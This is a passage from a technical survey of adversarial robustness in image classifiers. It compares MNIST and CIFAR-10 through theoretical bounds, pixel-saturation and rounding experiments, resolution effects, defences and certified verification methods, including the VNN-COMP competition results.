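For CIFAR-10, they estimated the smoothness of an image generator with 100 random inputs. According to the resulting bound, at least a quarter of the images have an adversarial perturbation no longer than a tenth of the image's length. The most robust network they tested, which was adversarially trained, already failed on a quarter of images at 0.2% of the image's length. So even if the bound is correct, it is too loose to explain why current models fail. Their experiments cover CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but not MNIST.

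Whether real images meet the assumption is also doubtful. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, object that the bound applies equally to human vision, although people easily recognise most images that fool a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if people really are robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many inputs. A smooth generator must also produce in-between pictures. If z moves gradually from a frog to a truck, the image changes gradually too, and at some point the label flips between two almost identical images. Fawzi and colleagues also allow generators that jump, but then the theorem gives no limit for changes smaller than the jump.

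### How far apart the classes lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether such near-identical pairs occur in real datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each image, they searched for the training image with a different label that was closest in ℓ∞ distance.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Twice the customary budget |
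|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.063 |

The distance between images of different classes is compared with twice the attacker's budget ε because two images 2ε apart can be made identical by moving each one by ε. Yang and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 for MNIST, but the distance is also more than twice the customary 0.3.

They then prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to every change smaller than r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An image moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label cannot change. This contradicts the claim that robustness must reduce clean accuracy, at least for data separated this way.

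Yang and colleagues found that the images in both datasets meet the condition, but the theorem requires it of every image that could occur. They argue that any closer pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. Separation in the ℓ∞ norm is also a weak property. A distance of 0.737 means only that two digits with different labels differ by at least that much at some pixel, and two handwritten sevens with slightly displaced strokes will usually differ by as much. The result makes it plausible that a robust classifier exists, but it doesn't help to find one, because constructing the classifier in the proof requires knowing the full extent of each class in advance.

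### Limits computed from the images

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) calculate limits directly from the datasets in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. They look for pairs of images from different classes that an attacker can turn into the same image. Any classifier must get at least one image of each pair wrong. If 2,000 images from each of two classes contain 200 such pairs with no image in common, every classifier makes at least 200 errors on the 4,000 images, a robust error of at least 5%.

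Bhagoji and colleagues computed the largest number of colliding pairs for threes and sevens in MNIST and for cats and horses in CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞ changes, the classes were too far apart to give an interesting bound, consistent with the distances Yang and colleagues found. Under ℓ2 changes, the unavoidable error rose with the budget, but trained networks had higher error than this minimum, and training failed completely above a budget of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. These bounds apply to the sampled images, and a larger sample could contain more colliding pairs. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) presents faster algorithms for bounds with more than two classes and tests them on both datasets.

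In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), Prescott, Zhang and Evans tested concentration of measure, the mechanism behind the cube and generator results. In some high-dimensional distributions, almost every point is close to any region of moderate size, so if a classifier errs on such a region, an attacker can push nearly every input into it. To represent a classifier's errors, Prescott and colleagues searched for a region that contained at least 5% of CIFAR-10 images and gained as few as possible when expanded by 8/255 in every direction. The best region they found grew only from 5.2% to 6.3% of the images. On MNIST, with a minimum of 1% and an expansion of 0.3, the best region grew from 1.25% to 1.75%. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), which used a less effective search, had reported 18.1% after expansion for CIFAR-10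 and 7.2% for MNIST.

Concentration therefore does not rule out a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5% clean error and 6.3% robust error. The strongest model that Wang started from in 2026 still had a robust error of about 26%. Prescott and colleagues note that the classifier implied by their calculation may be impossible to learn. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also criticizes the calculation for ignoring the labels. A region chosen only because it grows slowly may not resemble the images that a real classifier gets wrong, so the true limit may be stricter.

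### Robust learning can need more examples

Even if robust classifiers exist for these datasets, there may be too few training images to learn one. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simple model with two classes. Each example is x = yθ + noise, where the label y is +1 or −1, θ is an unknown pattern of d numbers with a typical size of 1, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). The noise in each number may be larger than the pattern, but there are so many numbers that a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies that example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

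An attacker can shift this classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one training example, the weights are mostly noise of size d^(1/4), so the shift is roughly ε × d × d^(1/4), while the pattern contributes only about d to the score. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, and the pattern outweighs the attack once

$$n\ \gtrsim\ \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

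Here ε is a moderate fraction of the pattern's size. When ε is much smaller, one example is still enough. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning method can succeed with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples. With so few, even the best estimate of θ is small in every coordinate, so the attacker can subtract it from one class and add it to the other. This makes the two classes indistinguishable to anyone who has seen only those examples. Bhagoji and colleagues later calculated the exact minimum error in this model and closed the logarithmic gap.

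In the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, the Bernoulli model, every input value is +1 or −1. Each value matches the pattern of its class with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is proportional to d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for ordinary learning, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust, about ε²d / log d. But a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust.

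Schmidt and colleagues use this contrast to explain the difference between the two image datasets. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding them should help. Networks with a fixed rounding layer did need far fewer MNIST images to become robust, but the same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. In their adversarial training runs, robust accuracy on MNIST was about 90%, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, the network resisted attacks on nearly all training images but on only 47% of test images.

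Neither dataset fits these models exactly, since both have ten classes and neighbouring pixels are not independent. MNIST has the one property that the rounding argument depends on. For CIFAR-10, the Gaussian theorem cannot give the number of photographs required, and the main evidence of a data limit is the large gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. Yang and colleagues found the same gap, about 50 percentage points, in their own adversarially trained network. They reduced it with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, but robust accuracy on test images rose only from 48.6% to 52.3% for their best method and fell slightly for plain adversarial training.

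The extra data requirement can be far larger than √d. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct inputs in which all values but the last are random signs. The label is an arbitrary function of these signs, and the last value also encodes the label but is tiny. An ordinary classifier uses the last value and is always right. An attacker can erase that value, so a robust classifier has to learn the function itself. With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, this is already infeasible for inputs of 23 values. The 22 signs have about 4.2 million combinations, the training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and any method can only guess on the rest. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but no method gets above 51% robust accuracy on average.

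CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 components, ordered from most to least variation. Removing the first 512 left only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. They then kept the first 16 components and those after the 512th. On these images, ordinary training reached 86% accuracy, but robust training reached only 35%.

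Prach and Lampert also trained provably robust networks on subsets of different sizes. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. More computing time on the same images helped much less. One of their networks reached 61.7%, and at 5 points per doubling, reaching 90% would take well over 2 million images. The true number is probably higher, because the gains shrink as accuracy approaches its maximum, as they did on MNIST. Other researchers had already begun adding artificially generated images to make up for the lack of data, and when Prach and Lampert did the same, certified accuracy kept rising.

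## Experiments that change the dataset and keep the method

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in subject, colour, image size and shading all at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters for robustness. The same problem affects *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which found that a one-step attack reduced accuracy less on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ding and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by altering only the pixel values of each dataset and keeping the pictures, labels and training method the same. They had reason to expect an effect, because their theoretical result showed that even a reversible change to the images can alter the robust error.

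### Pushing pixels towards black and white

Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, while CIFAR-10 pixels take the whole range of values in between. Ding and colleagues made each dataset more like the other. On CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which replaces every pixel value x with

$$\hat{x}^{(p)} = \frac{\text{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac{1}{2}$$

At level p = 2 the image is unchanged. Higher levels push values away from mid-grey (0.5) towards 0 or 1, and at p = ∞ every value becomes 0 or 1. Levels below 2 pull values towards mid-grey. For example, a pixel with value x = 0.52 is slightly lighter than mid-grey. Here 2x − 1 is 0.04, and at level 16 the exponent is 1/8, so the new value is 0.04^(1/8)/2 + 0.5 = 0.83. In the original image, an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, can make this pixel darker than mid-grey. After saturation the pixel is 0.33 away from mid-grey,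 more than ten times the budget.

The MNIST experiments used a smoothed version and a binarized version of the dataset. Smoothing replaces each pixel with the average of a small square around it if that average is higher than the original value. The white strokes stay white and gain a grey halo. Binarizing rounds every pixel to 0 or 1.

For each version, Ding and colleagues trained one network normally and another with adversarial training, and tested both on images of the same version. Their robust accuracies are accuracies under PGD at the customary budgets, with 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

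| Saturation level | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Robust accuracy rose from 43.2% on the original images to 79.7% on the fully rounded ones, while the same networks' clean accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. Full rounding destroys information, since clean accuracy under ordinary training also dropped to 80.3%. Level 8 is a better comparison because ordinary training still reached 93.3% there. The images were hardly more difficult to classify than the originals, yet robust accuracy was 35 points higher. At level 16, PGD could change only 1.6% of the adversarially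 trained network's predictions, so nearly all of its errors under attack were mistakes it also made on clean images.

Smoothing had the opposite effect on MNIST. Robust accuracy was 98.1% on binarized digits, 95.1% on the originals, 89.6% after smoothing over 5 × 5 pixel squares and 83.1% after smoothing over 8 × 8 squares. Ordinary training reached at least 98.5% clean accuracy on every version. A stronger attack would probably lower all the robust accuracies, perhaps by different amounts, but its effect would have to be very uneven to remove a gap of 35 points.

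Saturation does not protect ordinary photographs from attack. In these experiments the attacker alters the image after saturation, whereas a program that saturated incoming photographs would receive images the attacker had already changed. If the attacker lowers the pixel in the example from 0.52 to 0.49, saturation at level 16 turns it into 0.19 instead of 0.83, so a change of 0.03 becomes one of 0.64. This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that a rounding layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

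### Brighter photographs and outlined clothes

Heavy saturation is artificial, but photographs do vary in brightness. Ding and colleagues also made versions of CIFAR-10 by raising each pixel value to a power γ between 0.6 and 1.4, a standard way to adjust exposure. A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.66 at γ = 0.6 and 0.38 at γ = 1.4. Ordinary training gave almost the same clean accuracy on every version. With adversarial training, clean and robust accuracy varied widely, even though each network was trained from scratch and tested on the same version.

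A likely reason is that changing the exposure widens the differences between some shades and narrows them between others, while the attacker's budget stays fixed. At γ = 0.6, a difference of 0.01 between two dark shades near 0.1 grows to about 0.015, and the same difference between two bright shades near 0.9 shrinks to about 0.006. One training method could therefore get different robustness scores on two sets of photographs of the same objects only because the cameras had different settings.

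Ding and colleagues also used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. They ran an edge detector over the pictures to make a second version that shows only the clothes' outlines, in white on black.

| Version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, edges only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

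The outlines contain less information, so ordinary networks do worse on them, but adversarially trained networks are far more robust on them than on the full pictures. The attack lowered accuracy by 16 points on the full pictures and by less than one point on the outlines. A dataset can therefore be harder than another for ordinary accuracy but easier for robustness. Ding and colleagues advise choosing test datasets that are "harder in the right way".

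Part of the gap may come from the attack budget. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3, as on MNIST, but fabric has intermediate shades, and a change that large can erase differences between them that a person would also rely on.

### What failed to explain the effect

Ding and colleagues tried to find out why saturated images are easier to defend. One possibility was that the attacker has less room to change them. A pixel value of 0.5 can go up or down by the full budget, but a value of 0 can only go up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and the restrictions multiply across them. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the volume of permitted changes was smaller by a factor of about 2^2,988 for fully rounded CIFAR-10 images than for the originals.

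To test this, they let the attacker go beyond the valid range, so that every pixel could move by the full budget in both directions. If the saturated images had been robust because their pixels had less room to move, robust accuracy should have dropped sharply. But it stayed at 64.0% at level 4 and fell only from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully rounded images. The largest drop was on binarized MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%. Most of the extra room evidently lies in directions that do not help the attacker.

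The distance between classes was a more promising candidate. For each image, Ding and colleagues averaged the ℓ2 distances to the nearest tenth of the images with other labels. They then averaged the smallest tenth of these values in each class. On CIFAR-10, this distance grew steadily with saturation, and across the altered datasets it correlated strongly with robust accuracy.

They then made datasets whose classes were equally far apart. Starting from original or binarized MNIST, they reduced the contrast by replacing each pixel value x with α(x − 0.5) + 0.5, until the classes were as close together as in a smoothed version. At the same distance of 6.85, robust accuracy was 89.6% on smoothed digits, 94.9% on reduced-contrast original digits and 98.5% on reduced-contrast binarized digits, so the error rate on smoothed digits was about seven times that on binarized ones.

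Neither larger networks nor more data fully removed the differences. On the original CIFAR-10 images, making the network sixteen times wider raised robust accuracy from 32.4% to 90.3% on training images, but only from 35.0% to 43.2% on test images. A network of intermediate width did slightly better on test images, at 45.5%. Saturation had a much larger effect, since even the narrowest network reached 65.0% on test images at level 16. More training images helped on every version of CIFAR-10, up to the full 50,000, while on MNIST the gains stopped at about 27,000. Ding and colleagues said they had no definitive explanation.

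### One pixel under a rounding rule

Nearly black and white images are a special case because rounding can remove an attacker's changes. Suppose that a program rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying a digit, with the cut at 0.5, and that the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3. The attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, but the program rounds them back to 0 and 1, so the classifier receives the same values as it would without the attack.

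Only grey pixels remain vulnerable. If a pixel at the edge of a stroke has a value of 0.4, the attacker can raise it to 0.7, so that it rounds to 1 instead of 0. Smoothing creates many such pixels. For example, if ten of the 25 pixels in a 5 × 5 square are white and the rest are black, smoothing raises a black pixel at the centre to 0.4. Binarized digits have no grey pixels, so rounding removes every permitted change.

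This also suggests why equal distances between classes did not give equal robustness. In the shrunken binarized digits, black had become about 0.1 and white about 0.9. A budget of 0.3 can move these values only to 0.4 and 0.6, so rounding would still recover every pixel. A CIFAR-10 photograph has many values close to any cut-off, so even a budget of 0.03 can push some of them across it.

Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training produced a similar effect without an explicit rounding step. They examined two robust MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The first layer had 32 filters, but both networks used only three, each of which took its input from a single pixel. Such a filter computes max(αx − β, 0) for constants α and β, so it outputs zero for every pixel darker than β/α. A change to a dark pixel has no effect unless it lifts the pixel above that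 threshold. In effect, the network first made three copies of the digit with different thresholds and then classified those. A network with the same design trained in the ordinary way had no such filters.

Thresholds alone did not make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand and trained it without adversarial examples, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. The robust networks had also learned very uneven default biases toward the ten digits, probably because this made them less likely to predict the digits that are easiest to attack.

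### The same digits under other norms

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues measured how much of this robustness rounding alone provides. They trained an ordinary network on digits with rounded pixel values, without adversarial examples, and compared it with the public model of Mądry and colleagues. They used many attacks and counted an image as robust only if all of them failed. They tested ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, as well as a limit on the number of changed pixels that let those pixels take any value.

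| Model | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ change up to 0.3 | ℓ2 change up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| One generative model per digit | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| The same with rounding | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Rounding raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 0% to 64%, so a network can make much of the progress on the standard MNIST test without recognising digits more robustly. The adversarially trained network did better at a budget of 0.3, the value it was trained for, but its advantage disappeared just beyond that. The median ℓ∞ change needed to cause an error was 0.34 for both models.

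Under an ℓ2 limit, a threshold offers little protection, because the attacker can concentrate the whole change on a few pixels. Moving a black pixel across a cut at 0.5 takes a change of 0.5, so an attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 1.5 can flip nine pixels (√9 × 0.5 = 1.5). The adversarially trained network was weakest when the attacker could choose a few pixels and change them completely. Schott and colleagues added black and white specks until the network made a mistake, then restored pixels one at a time while the mistake remained. For half of the digits, changing four or fewer pixels was enough to cause a mistake, compared with nine or fewer for the ordinary network.

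Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with PGD and found it considerably resistant to ℓ2 perturbations, with fairly good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. Schott and colleagues obtained similar results with gradient attacks, but an attack that uses only the predicted labels fooled the network with a median ℓ2 change of 1.4, close to the 1.1 for an undefended network. Threshold filters are a plausible cause of the difference, since a pixel below the threshold has a gradient of zero and gives PGD no direction to follow.

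The last two rows of the table show a classifier from Schott and colleagues that has a separate generative model for each digit. Given an image, it searches for the closest match that each model can produce and picks the digit whose model fits the image best. This gave much better protection against ℓ2 changes, and the smallest successful changes often made a digit look partly like another one. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that gradient attacks are harder to run on this design, so its scores may be too high. The method transferred badly to CIFAR-10, where a preliminary version reached only 54% clean accuracy.

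### The same pictures with more pixels

CIFAR-10 images are also much smaller than the photographs most systems handle. If an attacker changes all n values of an image by the full ℓ∞ budget ε, the change has an ℓ2 length of ε√n. That length is 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 on MNIST, 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.7 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 × √150,528 ≈ 6.1 on ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels. The ImageNet attacker can change each value only half as much as the CIFAR-10 attacker, but the largest possible change is 3.5 times as long in ℓ2.

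These lengths exaggerate the difference, because larger images are also longer in the ℓ2 norm. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to 224 × 224 pixels makes both the image and a uniform change to it seven times as long. To learn whether more pixels help an attacker, researchers have to compare the same images at several sizes.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, varied input size by shrinking high-resolution images in steps. They trained several kinds of networks, including some with defences, and attacked them with perturbations bounded in ℓ2 norm. Attacks consistently needed less distortion to reach a given success rate as resolution rose. An earlier experiment enlarged MNIST by copying each pixel into a block of identical pixels, but they consider it inconclusive because the digits are so simple.

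They also tested attacks that must produce one particular wrong label. These needed slightly larger changes to the image than attacks that accept any wrong label, and the difference shrank as images got larger.

The result is hard to explain with theories based on concentration of measure, which typically assume that the images of a class are widely spread. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the share of possible inputs that belongs to real classes shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. This should make robust classification easier in principle, but attacks became easier instead. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the interaction of geometry and data or the design of neural networks.

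More pixels may also make an attack easier to notice. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, combined undefended networks with a simple detector. It splits an image into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform and uses the strength of each pattern to judge whether someone has altered the image. They then multiplied the attack's success rate by the share of altered images that the detector missed. For AutoAttack on ImageNet pictures at three sizes, the rates of undetected success were:

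| ℓ∞ budget | 32 × 32 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 11.0% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| 4/255 | 27.3% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| 2/255 | 45.7% | 40.0% | 41.0% |
| 1/255 | 48.8% | 54.6% | 47.3% |

Larger images made AutoAttack's changes much easier to detect at a budget of 8/255, the standard for CIFAR-10, probably because the detector had more pixels in which to find the same kind of pattern. At 1/255, detection did not improve with image size, and the detector missed about half of the altered images, no better than guessing. At all three sizes, it also missed about half of the images altered by two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

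Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on low-resolution data such as CIFAR-10 do not generalize well to larger images. Their figures support a narrower claim, because resolution is clearly not the only influence. At 8/255, the same detector caught all of AutoAttack's changes on CIFAR-10 but missed 11% on ImageNet pictures of the same size. The attacks also weren't designed to evade the detector, whereas a real attacker who knew about it would try to.

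Their tests on photographs of celebrities agree better with the findings of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. The networks had to recognise hair colour, and the attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255. Without a detector, AutoAttack's success rate rose with resolution, from 27.7% of images at 32 × 32 pixels to 69.9% at 64 × 64 and 98.0% at 128 × 128.

### Defences on larger photographs

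JumpReLU is sometimes given as an example of a defence that works on small datasets and fails on large ones. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, wanted to protect networks that developers had already trained. Many networks pass each internal signal z through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones alone. JumpReLU also replaces small positive values with 0:

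$$J(z)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } z\le\kappa\\ z & \text{if } z>\kappa\end{cases}$$

The small signals caused by a perturbation should often stay below the threshold κ and disappear. A higher κ blocks more of them but also lowers clean accuracy. The developer can tune κ without retraining the network. On CIFAR-10, the threshold raised the accuracy of one adversarially trained network under PGD from 60.4% to 70.3%, and of another from 54.0% to 66.4%. The attacker prepared the images on the unmodified network, without knowing about the threshold, which makes the attack weaker.

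In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) write that JumpReLU works well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but "is not effective on ImageNet". They cite the original JumpReLU paper by Erichson and colleagues, who tested only on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because researchers used those datasets most. That paper therefore cannot support a claim about ImageNet. JumpReLU may still fail there, but it is weak evidence that defences in general do not carry over to larger images.

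Pestana and colleagues provide better evidence that the choice of pictures matters even among large photographs. They downloaded a million recent images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, using the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as search terms. Three networks all classified 434,337 of them correctly. The researchers assembled a set of images that all three networks classified correctly and that were also hard to attack. They then applied the same attacks and defences to this set and to a less robust one.

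One of the defences applies a random series of operations, such as blurring and compression, to each image before classification. With the same network and a PGD attack at a budget of 0.01, accuracy was 13% on the less robust images and 95.9% on the robust ones. At a budget of 0.04, the figures were 8% and 40.9%. The gap is partly due to how the images were selected, since the undefended network already resisted the weaker attack on every image in the robust set and on none in the less robust set. But researchers commonly test ImageNet defences on a subset of the images, and a subset with many robust images can make a poor defence look good.

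## Proofs of robustness and checks by human labellers

A failed attack does not show that a model is robust, so some researchers try to prove robustness instead. A proof covers every permitted change to an image, including those no attacker has tried. Researchers have obtained such proofs mainly for small images and small networks. The proofs concern only pixel values, so someone still has to check what people see in the altered images.

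### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. A program passes a lower and an upper limit for each pixel through the network, instead of a single value. For example, a model with two inputs and the weights 1 and −2 has the score x₁ − 2x₂. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. For the input (0.5, 0.2), the score is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the model predicts class A.

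If the attacker's budget ε is 0.1, the first input can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. The score is lowest when the first input is as small as possible and the second as large as possible:

$$0.4-2\times 0.3=-0.2 \qquad\qquad 0.6-2\times 0.1=0.4$$

The scores range from −0.2 to 0.4, so the program cannot certify the input. With ε = 0.03, the same calculation gives a lowest score of 0.47 − 0.46 = 0.01 and a highest score of 0.53 − 0.34 = 0.19. Every permitted input gets a positive score, which proves that no attack within this limit can succeed. The score can move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 3ε, so the proof works for any ε below 0.1/3, or about 0.033.

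These limits are exact because the model has only one layer. An attacker can reach −0.2 with the input (0.4, 0.3). In deeper networks the limits become too wide. Suppose that x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, that two neurons compute max(x, 0) and max(x − 0.1, 0), and that the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0.1. But the neurons' intervals are 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.5, and subtracting them gives −0.1 to 0.3. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest value of one neuron with the highest value of the other, even though the two rise and fall together. The excess width grows from layer to layer, so a proof may fail only because the limits are too wide. Developers therefore often train networks to keep the intervals narrow, which usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

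### Exact verification

Tighter methods track how each neuron depends on the input. In the last example, a program that keeps the formulas x and x − 0.1 gets the correct difference of 0.1. ReLU, which replaces negative signals with 0, makes this harder. If a signal z is certainly positive or certainly negative, the output is still a simple formula, but if z could be either, the program has to approximate. For z between −0.2 and 0.4, it can bound ReLU from above with a straight line that rises from 0 to 0.4. At z = 0, this line gives 0.13, although the true output is 0.

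An exact verifier removes this error by splitting the problem into one case where z is negative and one where it is positive. ReLU is a straight line in each. The verifier computes new bounds for both cases, drops any case in which the bounds prove the label correct, and splits the others on another undecided neuron. Given enough time, this method, called branch and bound, ends with a complete proof or an actual adversarial example. But m undecided neurons can produce up to 2^m cases, which is more than a million for twenty neurons. Good bounds and a good choice of which neuron to split next eliminate most of these cases early. Davis (2026) made two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, consistently faster by having them look ahead before choosing a split.

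This growth in the number of cases is the main reason exact proofs have been limited to small images. Larger images usually need larger networks with more undecided neurons, and each image needs its own proof. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a single proof can take several days. Even for ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each, checking one property originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished.

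### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the inside of the network altogether. A program adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, asks the network for a label, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The most frequent label is the answer. If the network gives that label with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

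$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal distribution that has a share p of the values below it. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from p and σ alone.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "frog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the images labelled "frog" from all others. Since 90% of the copies fall on the "frog" side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image. An attacker who moves the image that far straight towards the boundary splits the copies evenly, and any smaller move leaves "frog" with a majority.

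Smoothing needs only the network's predictions, so it works for networks of any size. However, the program has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, which makes the guarantee statistical. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 0.99993. This limits the radius to 1.9 at σ = 0.5. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, which needs many predictions for every image.

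A given ℓ2 radius also offers less protection per pixel on larger images. A radius of 0.64 protects against changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2.9 steps on the 0–255 scale, but by only 0.4 steps in a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, a tenth of the usual budget.

### What researchers have certified

Certified accuracy is also much higher on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. In 2019, Huan Zhang and colleagues trained networks with a mixture of interval bounds and tighter linear bounds. They certified 93% of MNIST test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and 87% at 0.4, but only 33% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The 61.7% that Prach and Lampert reported for CIFAR-10 applies to a much milder ℓ2 budget of 36/255.

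On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 in 2019. Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and others raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a pretrained image generator to remove the noise added for certification before classifying the images. Changing every pixel value in a photograph by just one intensity level would exceed a radius of 0.5, so the 71% does not mean that ImageNet is easier to certify than CIFAR-10.

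Ding and colleagues found that the pixel values alone can greatly affect how many images can be proved robust. They used a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines and trains the network to do well in the worst case these lines allow. On binarised MNIST, they could not prove robustness for 3.00% of the test images. The network mislabelled 2.35% of the images without an attack, so almost every correctly classified image had a proof. On the original digits, the same method left 37.70% of the images without a proof, and on CIFAR-10 it left more.

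Binarised pixels probably help because they leave fewer neurons whose state is uncertain. A perturbation of at most 0.3 cannot move a black or white pixel across a threshold of 0.5, so a neuron with that threshold is certainly on or certainly off. A grey pixel may end up on either side, so the program has to approximate. Ding and colleagues' adversarially trained networks differed by only three percentage points between the two versions of MNIST under PGD attack. Those networks were trained with a different method, and PGD may have missed some weaknesses, but the small difference suggests that much of the 35-point gap in provable error comes from loose bounds.

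### The verification competition

Since 2020, developers of verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a time limit and a property to prove, for instance that no change within the budget alters an image's label. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong result loses 150. The organisers then scale the scores on each benchmark, or set of related tasks, so that the best tool gets 100.

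In 2025, α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. The winner solved 2,575 tasks, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on using graphics processors to compute linear bounds inside a branch-and-bound search.

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 tasks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and PyRAT came third. A deliberately simple entry that runs PGD and then tries linear bounds without splitting finished ninth.

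These totals are a poor measure of certified accuracy, because the tasks are not a random sample of images. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a basic linear method could certify. For a benchmark with transformers, a more complicated kind of network, they also removed CIFAR-10 images that a strong PGD attack could break. They cut the transformers down to two or three layers and set the budget at 1/255, an eighth of the usual size. These networks classified only about 60% of clean images correctly.

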